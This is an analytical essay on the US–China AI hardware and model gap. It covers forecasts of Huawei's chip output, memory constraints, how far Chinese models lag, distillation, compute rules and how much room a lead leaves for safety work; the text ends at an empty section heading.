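Tripling every year would be hard to sustain. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each yearly generation, so in principle it needs only 50% more chips each year to triple total computing power. But most of the extra speed has to come from larger dies or more dies per chip, because SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, according to Epoch AI. A chip four times as fast would therefore need more than three times as much silicon, unless Huawei also improves the design. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by only a third a year, from 45,000 wafers a month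 at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei can grow faster than that for a while by using wafers that now go to phone chips and by raising yields, but both sources of growth run out.

The leader's growth cannot continue indefinitely either. Nine years of growth at 2.1× a year would multiply Nvidia's output by about 800. A forecast that puts parity a decade away is therefore largely a guess about when the leader will slow down.

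### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Epoch AI's main forecast counts only Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output of these chips will rise from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, while Nvidia's output rises to nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's, and the gap stays above 20× even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

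Over those two years, HBM supply would account for less of the gap and compute per gigabyte of memory for more. CXMT should be putting 100,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then fall from 73× to 11×. But its advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7× to 9×, so the total compute gap would only halve, from about 200× to 100×. The memory bandwidth gap would fall from 71× to 32×.

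The 9× figure is uncertain because it depends on Rubin Ultra, an Nvidia chip that may not reach customers until 2028. Early reports put its memory at a terabyte, but more recent ones suggest Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If each chip had more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same memory supply, and the gap would be smaller.

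Huawei will probably make more compute in 2028 than this forecast shows, because the forecast leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep using slower memory, but Huawei has since announced the 960PR, a successor to the 950PR. If the 960PR also uses slower memory instead of HBM and is about as fast as an H100, two million of them would raise Huawei's share in 2028 from 1% to about 3%.

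Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that by the end of that year China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and puts 30% of them into HBM, which would give it 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e. The wafer assumption is optimistic, since Epoch AI cites an estimate of 1.4 million for China's DRAM capacity. With that many wafers and the same 30% share, Huawei could make about 8 to 13 million H100e.

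The calculation also assumes that only memory limits production. It uses a chip that is eight times as fast as the Ascend 950 and for which Huawei has published no specifications. If that chip needs nearly seven times as much silicon as the Ascend 950 and SMIC's yields stay at about 35%, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take 50,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. That is most or all of the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027. SMIC would need higher yields or more factories to supply both Huawei and its other customers.

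Huawei's total output would have to grow 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year, about as fast as Nvidia's, to go from 880,000 H100e in 2026 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI does not forecast Nvidia's output in 2030, so the table below extrapolates from Epoch's figure for 2028.

| Nvidia's yearly growth after 2028 | Nvidia's output in 2030 (H100e) | Gap with Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 6–8× |
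| 1.5× | 225 million | 13–19× |
| 2.1× | 440 million | 25–37× |

If Nvidia keeps its pace, the gap would be about as wide as it is now, or somewhat wider, even after four years of rapid expansion in Chinese memory.

The trend looks better for China if it starts from the 120,000 H100e that Huawei makes with Chinese HBM. Reaching 12–18 million from there requires output to grow 3.2× to 3.5× a year. If Huawei could sustain that while Nvidia grew 2.1× a year, the 200× gap would close between 2036 and 2039. The results from the two starting points differ so much because a large part of Huawei's output currently uses foreign memory, which will have to be replaced before Chinese memory adds much to the total.

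In December 2025, McGuire expected the gap to widen sooner. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and its compute as a share of Nvidia's falls from under 3% to 1%. In the aggressive case, Huawei makes twice as many chips, and the share falls from 4% to 2%. The share falls in both cases, even though Huawei's chip output doubles, because Nvidia makes 50% more chips and moves to much faster ones.

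Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about what Chinese factories could produce. They calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend chips. Huawei is also building its own factories, and some reports suggest that these could eventually produce more than SMIC. But finished chips need HBM as well as logic dies. Even with unlimited HBM, the 5 million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make in 2026 would equal only 3.8 million H100e, about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

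Some forecasters who expect China to stay well behind until 2027 think it could overtake the United States after 2030. By then China might have its own EUV machines, and American companies might be short of electricity. Epoch AI's forecast does not contradict this, because it hardly extends beyond 2030.

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would make. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's median estimate for Huawei was 400,000, with 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

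Huawei's planned die output for 2026 was also too low. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates only 430,000 910Cs for the year but about 3 million dies in total, because Huawei is making more than a million 950s with two dies each.

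Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. They did not foresee most of the other chips in that year's total, because Huawei had more foreign memory left than they expected and used slower memory for half of its chips.

Forecasts of China's installed compute have been too low as well. Tao reports that IDC expected 1,037 quintillion operations per second at the end of 2025 and 2,782 quintillion in 2028. The official count was 1,590 quintillion at the end of 2025 and 2,185 quintillion by September 2026. IDC may define capacity differently, but the official count will probably pass IDC's 2028 forecast in 2027.

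Forecasts of Huawei's position relative to Nvidia have been more accurate, though some were too favourable to Huawei. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that the bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips. They wrote that Chinese chips could reach parity as soon as the next generation, but warned that controls on HBM could prevent it. Huawei's next chip with HBM has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and less than a fifth of Rubin's 22 terabytes a second. The earlier trend was a poor guide because Huawei had been able to use Korean memory and TSMC dies.

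AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips and China 15%, and forecast little change through 2027. More recent estimates give the United States 72% and China 10% to 14%, so the forecast has been fairly accurate so far.

McGuire's aggressive case also got the ratio for 2026 about right, though it assumed more Huawei chips than Epoch AI now estimates. Anyone tracking only the number of Chinese chips would have been repeatedly surprised by China's progress, but that progress did not narrow the compute gap.

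This is a weak test of the forecasts, because the later figures are also estimates and some of them draw on the same sources. Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes.

### Huawei brings its next chip forward

In September 2026 Huawei announced that its Ascend 960DT chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early, according to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the same dates. Huawei plans to follow them with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, doubling arithmetic speed each time.

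*刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) gives the speed of Huawei's new chip, the 960DT, as 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which is about as fast as an H100 (one H100e). Huawei would reach that level a little over four years after Nvidia. Without the change of schedule, it would have taken about five.

While HBM is scarce, the 960DT will do little to increase Huawei's total compute output, because the same supply of memory would produce roughly the same amount of compute in fewer, faster chips. Caijing reports that a 960DT system of 4,096 chips has up to one petabyte of HBM, or about 250 gigabytes per chip. With that much memory, the 960DT provides about 4 H100e per terabyte of HBM. The 950DT provides about 3.5 in its full 144-gigabyte version and about 5 in the 96-gigabyte version that Huawei is probably making in 2026.

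The 4,096-chip system is also smaller than the one Huawei had planned, a 960 system of 15,488 chips that Epoch AI lists for late 2027. Huawei may still build the larger system, but a smaller one should be easier to deliver early.

Huawei says that its network technology can raise utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%, according to 李. If that holds in practice, each chip would do 1.75 times as much useful work. A follower whose compute grows 3× a year while the leader's grows 2.1× would then close the gap about a year and a half sooner, provided Nvidia made no similar improvement.

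However, *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reports that CXMT delayed its HBM3, the type of memory that the 950DT needs, to the second half of 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented the idea in May 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei presents Tau Scaling Law for transistor density and system performance* (2026). Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) reports that Huawei aims for its high-end chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that mass production at this level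 would contradict the industry consensus that chips at 5 nanometres and below require EUV.

Huawei would split a circuit between two layers, each made on a 5- to 7-nanometre-class process, and count the transistors in both layers against the area of one. The individual transistors would not get smaller. It would connect the layers with hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly, because the solder bumps in HBM are too large and too far apart for this. Some signals would then travel a short distance vertically instead of a long path across the die, which saves time and power.

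The first product is the 2026 Kirin, a phone chip. Huawei reports that it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous model. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* relays Huawei's claim that a gain of this size would normally take about three years of shrinking transistors. Huawei also reports a 41% cut in power and a 13% increase in peak clock speed, but Epoch AI notes that these figures describe different settings. The power saving comes when the chip runs slower, so a user cannot have both gains at once.

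An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. An Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Yield is also lower because the dies are larger. If 70% of phone dies work and Huawei bonds them without testing first, about half of the pairs will work. With 800-square-millimetre dies at the same defect density, only about 1% would. Bonding only dies that have passed a test avoids most of this loss, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, which cannot pick out the good dies.

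China can buy most of the equipment. Epoch AI finds that export controls do not cover the main bonding machines, and that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies also have decades of experience in packaging. But the controls cover some of the machines that make vertical connections through the silicon, which matter more when a chip has three or more layers.

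Huawei does not plan to stack logic in an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. Nvidia is expected to do so in 2028, in its Feynman generation, on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Epoch AI calculates that two stacked layers made on that process would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei aims for 400 million in its phone chips by 2031.

Stacking also does not save wafers, because a chip with two layers of logic needs roughly twice as much silicon as one with a single layer. LogicFolding could narrow the gap per chip and get more compute out of each gigabyte of memory, which Epoch AI expects to be Huawei's main weakness from 2028. But it would increase total output much less if SMIC's capacity were the limit.

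### Other events that would change the forecast

Chinese-made commercial EUV machines would not close the gap by themselves, even if they arrive by around 2030, which some experts doubt. SMIC was about four years behind TSMC even when it could still buy most of the equipment it wanted. EUV would probably let SMIC resume advancing from wherever it had stalled, but TSMC would still be ahead.

Chinese lithography machines may help memory production sooner. *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) describes a forecast that lithography will stop limiting Chinese production of DRAM and older logic chips after 2028, as domestic DUV machines arrive. Tom's Hardware is less optimistic, because toolmakers need time to increase production and chipmakers need time to learn to use the machines.

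**Looser controls.** If the United States let China buy HBM freely, Huawei could use the logic capacity it already has. No other policy change on this list would save Huawei as much time as quickly. If its output rose to the 3.8 million H100e implied by Patel and colleagues' estimate, the gap would fall from 25× to about 6×. With Huawei growing 3× a year and the leader 2.1×, closing the gap would then take five years instead of nine.

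Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling that much would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

Selling China finished Nvidia chips would increase its stock of compute without directly helping Huawei make more chips. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. By McGuire's estimate, the 2027 sales would be only about 3% of the compute Nvidia produces that year, but they would provide about five times as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output.

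**Tighter controls.** American policy has recently moved towards tighter controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect further laws after November's rule on rented compute. One bill, the MATCH Act, is intended to cut Chinese memory makers off from advanced immersion machines. Tom's Hardware describes a forecast that, if the bill works as planned, Chinese DRAM makers will be unable to expand for the next couple of years. Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 would then be too high, since they depend on CXMT expanding quickly.

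Nanos and colleagues also estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips to fill data centres drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They cite trade statistics in which China records importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of that difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. But the average price per server suggests that many contain AI chips. If the estimate is right, China has more compute today than most estimates show and could lose more from better enforcement.

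**A shortage of electricity or money in the United States.** Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, argued in January 2026 that electricity was becoming a tighter limit than chips. He predicted, according to investingLive, that China would reach about three times America's electricity output during 2026 and lead the world in AI compute. But China is short of chips, and spare electricity is of little use without them. A power shortage could still slow the growth of American data centres, and so slow the growth of the gap in installed compute. It would affect Nvidia's production less, because Nvidia could sell to countries with power to spare.

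A fall in investment would hit Nvidia directly. McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies will invest nine times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones by 2027, up from seven times. Private investors can withdraw that money quickly if AI earns less than they hope. A state-backed follower can keep building through a downturn, as Samsung did when it bought discounted equipment during a recession. A fall in investment is the most plausible way for the leader's growth to drop to 1.5× within a few years, although Chinese companies would probably cut their spending too.

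**A crisis over Taiwan.** A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would end most of Nvidia's production, and parity in yearly output could come within months. Huawei would suffer too. Patel and colleagues believe it still gets network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies.

The United States would keep its lead in installed compute for longer, even if American data centres received no new chips after 2026. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in 2026, in line with recent years, the United States would have about 47 million H100e and China about 7 million. Chinese output of 1.1 million H100e a year, doubling every year, would not close that gap until 2031. This estimate ignores chips that wear out and assumes that China's factories could still import what they need.

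### Catching up at the pace of Japan or Korea

The table shows how Huawei's production lag of 4.3 years would change if Huawei moved as fast relative to Nvidia as earlier followers did relative to their leaders. It assumes Nvidia grows 2.1× a year.

| Precedent | Speed relative to the leader | Huawei's growth at that speed | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan in DRAM, if it started three years behind | 2.0 | 4.4× a year | 4 |
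| Samsung in DRAM | 1.6 | 3.2× a year | 8 |
| Japan in DRAM, if it started one year behind | 1.3 | 2.7× a year | 13 |
| SMIC, from 28 to 7 nanometres | 1.0 | 2.1× a year | Never |

At Samsung's pace, Huawei would match Nvidia's production in about 2034. TSMC, which took 31 years to gain the lead in logic manufacturing, is not in the table because it has no comparable starting lag.

Huawei will probably close the gap more slowly than Samsung did. Samsung could buy the same machines as its Japanese rivals and only had to master memory. Huawei needs better memory, logic dies and packaging at the same time, and export controls restrict the equipment for the first two. SMIC's record is the closer precedent, though it measures progress between process nodes rather than production volume, which can grow faster. Closing the gap before 2034 would therefore most likely require Nvidia to slow down or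 the United States to relax its controls on memory.

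## How much lead in AI capability does a compute gap give?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best public American ones on broad tests. The hardware lag is much longer, at about four years in yearly chip production and a year and a half in installed compute. Chinese developers stay close because they can train on the answers of stronger American models, better algorithms spread quickly, and one training run needs only a small share of a country's chips. A compute advantage would give a longer lead if progress came to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems, especially systems that do AI research.

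### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar method. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and finds the capabilities and difficulties that best explain all the results:

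probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it included two whose tasks are not public, so developers cannot easily train for them. On one of these, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, they scored 97% and 100%. CAISI's estimate therefore seems more reliable than DeepSeek's, although outsiders cannot check the private tests.

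The lag was shorter for the next two leading Chinese models. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at building the visible parts of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up.

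The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Index, which gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of the ECI. It did worst at difficult mathematics, where it was behind an OpenAI model released seven months earlier.

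K3 was also weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 produced no such attacks.

| Chinese model | Measure | Lag |
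|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | ECI | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2–1.6 months |

The press often gives the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. These figures are nearly useless for forecasting because they depend on how hard the tests are. The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 was 3% on the mathematics test and 44% on the programming test.

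All these comparisons use released models, but the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the true gap might therefore be widening. For example, scaling01 recounts that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 arrived in June. A comparison of public models in May would have understated Anthropic's lead by up to three and a half months, less whatever time Chinese companies hold back their own models.

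### Why a sevenfold gap costs only months

Developers train models on all the chips they can use, including old, imported and rented ones. The installed stock of chips is therefore a better guide to model quality than this year's chip production, and the gap in installed stock is only about 7×.

Performance also rises slowly with compute. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in training compute improves a model by about the same amount, so having a seventh of the compute sets a developer back by less than one such improvement. Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips because they achieve the same result with less compute. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives "effective compute", and the formula for hardware lags also works for models if it uses effective compute instead of compute.

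The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 7× gap is a lag of 1.6 years. If, for illustration, algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the lag falls to about ten months. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the lag would be about a year.

This assumes both sides have the same algorithms. If the follower gets each improvement six months late, its lag grows by about three months. Improvements often spread faster than that. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, in January 2025. Ideas spread through published papers and through staff who change jobs, such as Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI.

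A follower also saves compute because it can see which of the leader's ideas worked and skip the failed experiments. Yao thinks Chinese companies are very good at improving existing methods but too risk-averse to find new ones. If that is right, copying can keep them within a few months of the leader but will not put them ahead.

### One training run needs few chips

A country with a small stock of compute can still train a large model if one developer gets enough of it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 104 billion of them to process each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 27-fold. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could do K3's main training run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically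 do it in about five. Moonshot has not published how much training data it used, so the estimate assumes the same amount as another Chinese developer used.

Those 50,000 Huawei chips provide about as much compute as 25,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of the compute that Chinese companies own or rent. But the main training run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, because the developer also has to test designs on smaller models and refine the finished one. Cunningham thinks the whole project would need 50,000 to 100,000 such chips for much of a year.

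Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has already trained a model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model, LongCat 2.0, took less than half the compute Cunningham estimates for K3 and is well below the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

China's compute is also split among many developers. Blablová and Rahman counted dozens competing for domestic chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts these dozens with America's three frontier companies and sees the variety as a strength. Having many developers may well help China find new ideas, but it leaves each one with less compute. The table applies the formula to a 7× national gap, assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that each country's developers share its compute equally.

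| How each country divides its compute | Gap between single developers | Model lag |
|---|---|---|
| China has one developer, America three | 2.3× | 4 months |
| Both have three | 7× | 10 months |
| China has ten, America three | 23× | 16 months |

The last row is probably closest to how China divides its compute today. eWeek reported that Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That gap would give a lag of one to two years under the formula. Since the measured lag is shorter, Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways.

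### Distillation

One of those ways is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the policy journal Just Security. On 8 September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said the companies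 spread their requests across many accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models for its Kimi K2 and K3.

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the advisory said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited Chinese progress to "technological self-reliance". The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, objected that the advisory gave no evidence. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but complain about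 its scale and about companies breaking the terms of use.

Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants tougher measures, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that America's lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation. The volumes are too small for distillation to have replaced ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 35 trillion that Meituan used for LongCat. But the last stages of training use far less data and strongly shape a model's skills, so good answers from a stronger model could matter much more there.

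Moonshot also had little time to learn from the newest models. The public had access to Fable 5 for only 37 days before K3's launch, so its answers could have affected only the end of K3's training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. That is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, which would have kept those answers out of Moonshot's data.

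The best evidence that distillation matters is the effect of American companies getting better at preventing it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Z.ai who said these companies' safeguards had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had predicted in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

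### What losing rented chips would do

Since November an American rule has restricted the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

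Less frequent releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose each model is five months behind when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to 11 months before the next model arrives, for an average of eight. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 17 months and averages 11.

The effect could be smaller for China as a whole, because other companies release models in the meantime. Rented chips make up a little over a third of Chinese companies' compute. Losing all of them would add two to three months to the lag of China's models if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Moonshot's estimated delay is longer, presumably because it depends more on overseas chips than the average Chinese developer.

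### When compute counts for more

If a follower has a seventh of the leader's compute, its best model will trail by less than the improvement that a tenfold increase in compute brings, but it can run only a seventh as many copies. If both sides have equally good AI agents and the leader can run seven million, the follower can run one million. The leader could use the extra agents to write more software or search for more security flaws, and benchmarks that test a single model would not measure this advantage.

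Serving customers can make the gap in research compute larger than the gap in total compute. Lin said that meeting daily demand already took most of Chinese companies' compute, while OpenAI and others put enormous resources into the next generation. Suppose the leader has 70 units of compute, the follower has 10, and each needs 7 to serve its customers. The leader has 63 left for research and the follower has 3, so a 7× gap in total compute becomes a 21× gap in research compute. Chinese companies reduce the compute they need to serve customers by publishing their models' weights, which lets customers run the models on their own chips.

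Reinforcement learning has made total compute more important, but it has also made weak chips more useful. A model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Cunningham notes that generating attempts takes most of the time, and that separate copies of the model can do this independently. Huawei's chips are relatively good at this work. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much as Huawei's 950DT when generating text, but eight to ten times as much in the main training run. A follower could therefore use its domestic chips to generate attempts and save its scarce Nvidia chips for the rest.

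### AI that does AI research

At present, China can stay close partly because it has plenty of skilled people, and export controls do not reduce their number. If AI systems could do most AI research, compute would determine how many researchers each side had, and a leader with seven times the compute would have about seven times as many. These AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI researchers and speed up the work again. A lead of a few months could then grow.

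How fast it would grow depends on how much extra researchers help. A simple way to express this is

speed of research ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, seven times as many researchers make progress seven times as fast, and if λ is 0, the extra researchers add nothing. The table shows what a seven-month lead becomes after a year if the follower keeps its present speed.

| λ | Leader's speed relative to the follower | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
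|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 1.6× | 9 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 10 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 7× | 11 months | 79 months |

Lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. This measure hardly changes even when the follower needs years to catch up, so a forecaster who watched only that could miss a rapidly growing lead. In July, scaling01 estimated that China's K3 was about five months behind by this measure, but that on current trends China would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch.

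The calculation leaves out the feedback from better algorithms to better researchers, which would make the lead grow faster, and several things that would make it grow more slowly.

The follower would also have AI researchers, and they might be nearly as good. K3 already matches Fable 5 on a test of writing fast code for AI chips, a useful skill in AI research.

Researchers also need to run experiments, and extra researchers will achieve little if they spend their time waiting for chips. A shortage of chips would hold back both sides, but it is a weak argument against the value of a compute lead because the leader can also run more experiments.

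New ideas may get harder to find. The leader would then need more research for each advance, while the follower could still make easier advances or copy the leader's. If the follower learned of every new algorithm within months, most of what the leader's extra researchers discovered would soon benefit both.

The last point seems the most important, and it could either lengthen or shorten the lead. AI systems that do research do not move to a rival company, and their owner decides whether to publish their findings. If a company kept its best models for internal research, rivals would also have no answers from them to distil. But a new algorithm may fit on a few pages, so one leak or theft could give a rival the results of months of work.

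There is little sign so far that compute has begun to magnify the lead in this way. scaling01 estimates that Z.ai's models gain about 16 ECI points a year, and OpenAI's and Moonshot's about 14. Only Anthropic's are clearly faster, at 18 points, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included. Each trend rests on a handful of models, and the estimates date from July. If automated research begins to magnify the compute gap, the American companies with the most compute should all start to widen their lead over the Chinese ones, first in the models they use internally and later in public tests.

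## Does a longer lead leave more room for safety?

A longer lead gives the leading country more time to work on safety, but its companies may not use it that way. American companies race each other as well as China, so one that slows down alone can fall behind the others long before China catches up. A lead can even make a disaster more likely if the follower is close enough to take risks in the hope of winning.

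### How much delay a lead allows

Safety slack is the time or resources that a leader can spend on safety without losing first place. A leader that is eight months ahead, the upper end of recent estimates for the United States, could stop improving its models for eight months and use the time to test and fix them. It could also slow down instead of stopping. If it continues at a fraction v of the follower's speed, then

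slack = lead / (1 − v)

so it could work at half speed for 16 months. Either way, it reaches its next level of capability eight months later than it would have.

The lead in this formula is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which can be longer than the lag analysts usually measure. A pause might also slow the follower by leaving it nothing new to copy. If a third of its progress came from copying, an eight-month lead would last 12 months. Nobody knows the real share. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models can already do in public.

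Slack can also take the form of compute. A leader with seven times the follower's compute could in principle put six-sevenths of its own into safety research and still devote as much compute to capability as the follower does.

The value of a delay depends on when it comes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of four to eight months would not give the United States that much time.

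*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives another reason why speed matters. AI systems can help with safety research, but if development goes twice as fast, each generation has half as long to do that work before the next one replaces it.

### A model of racing and safety

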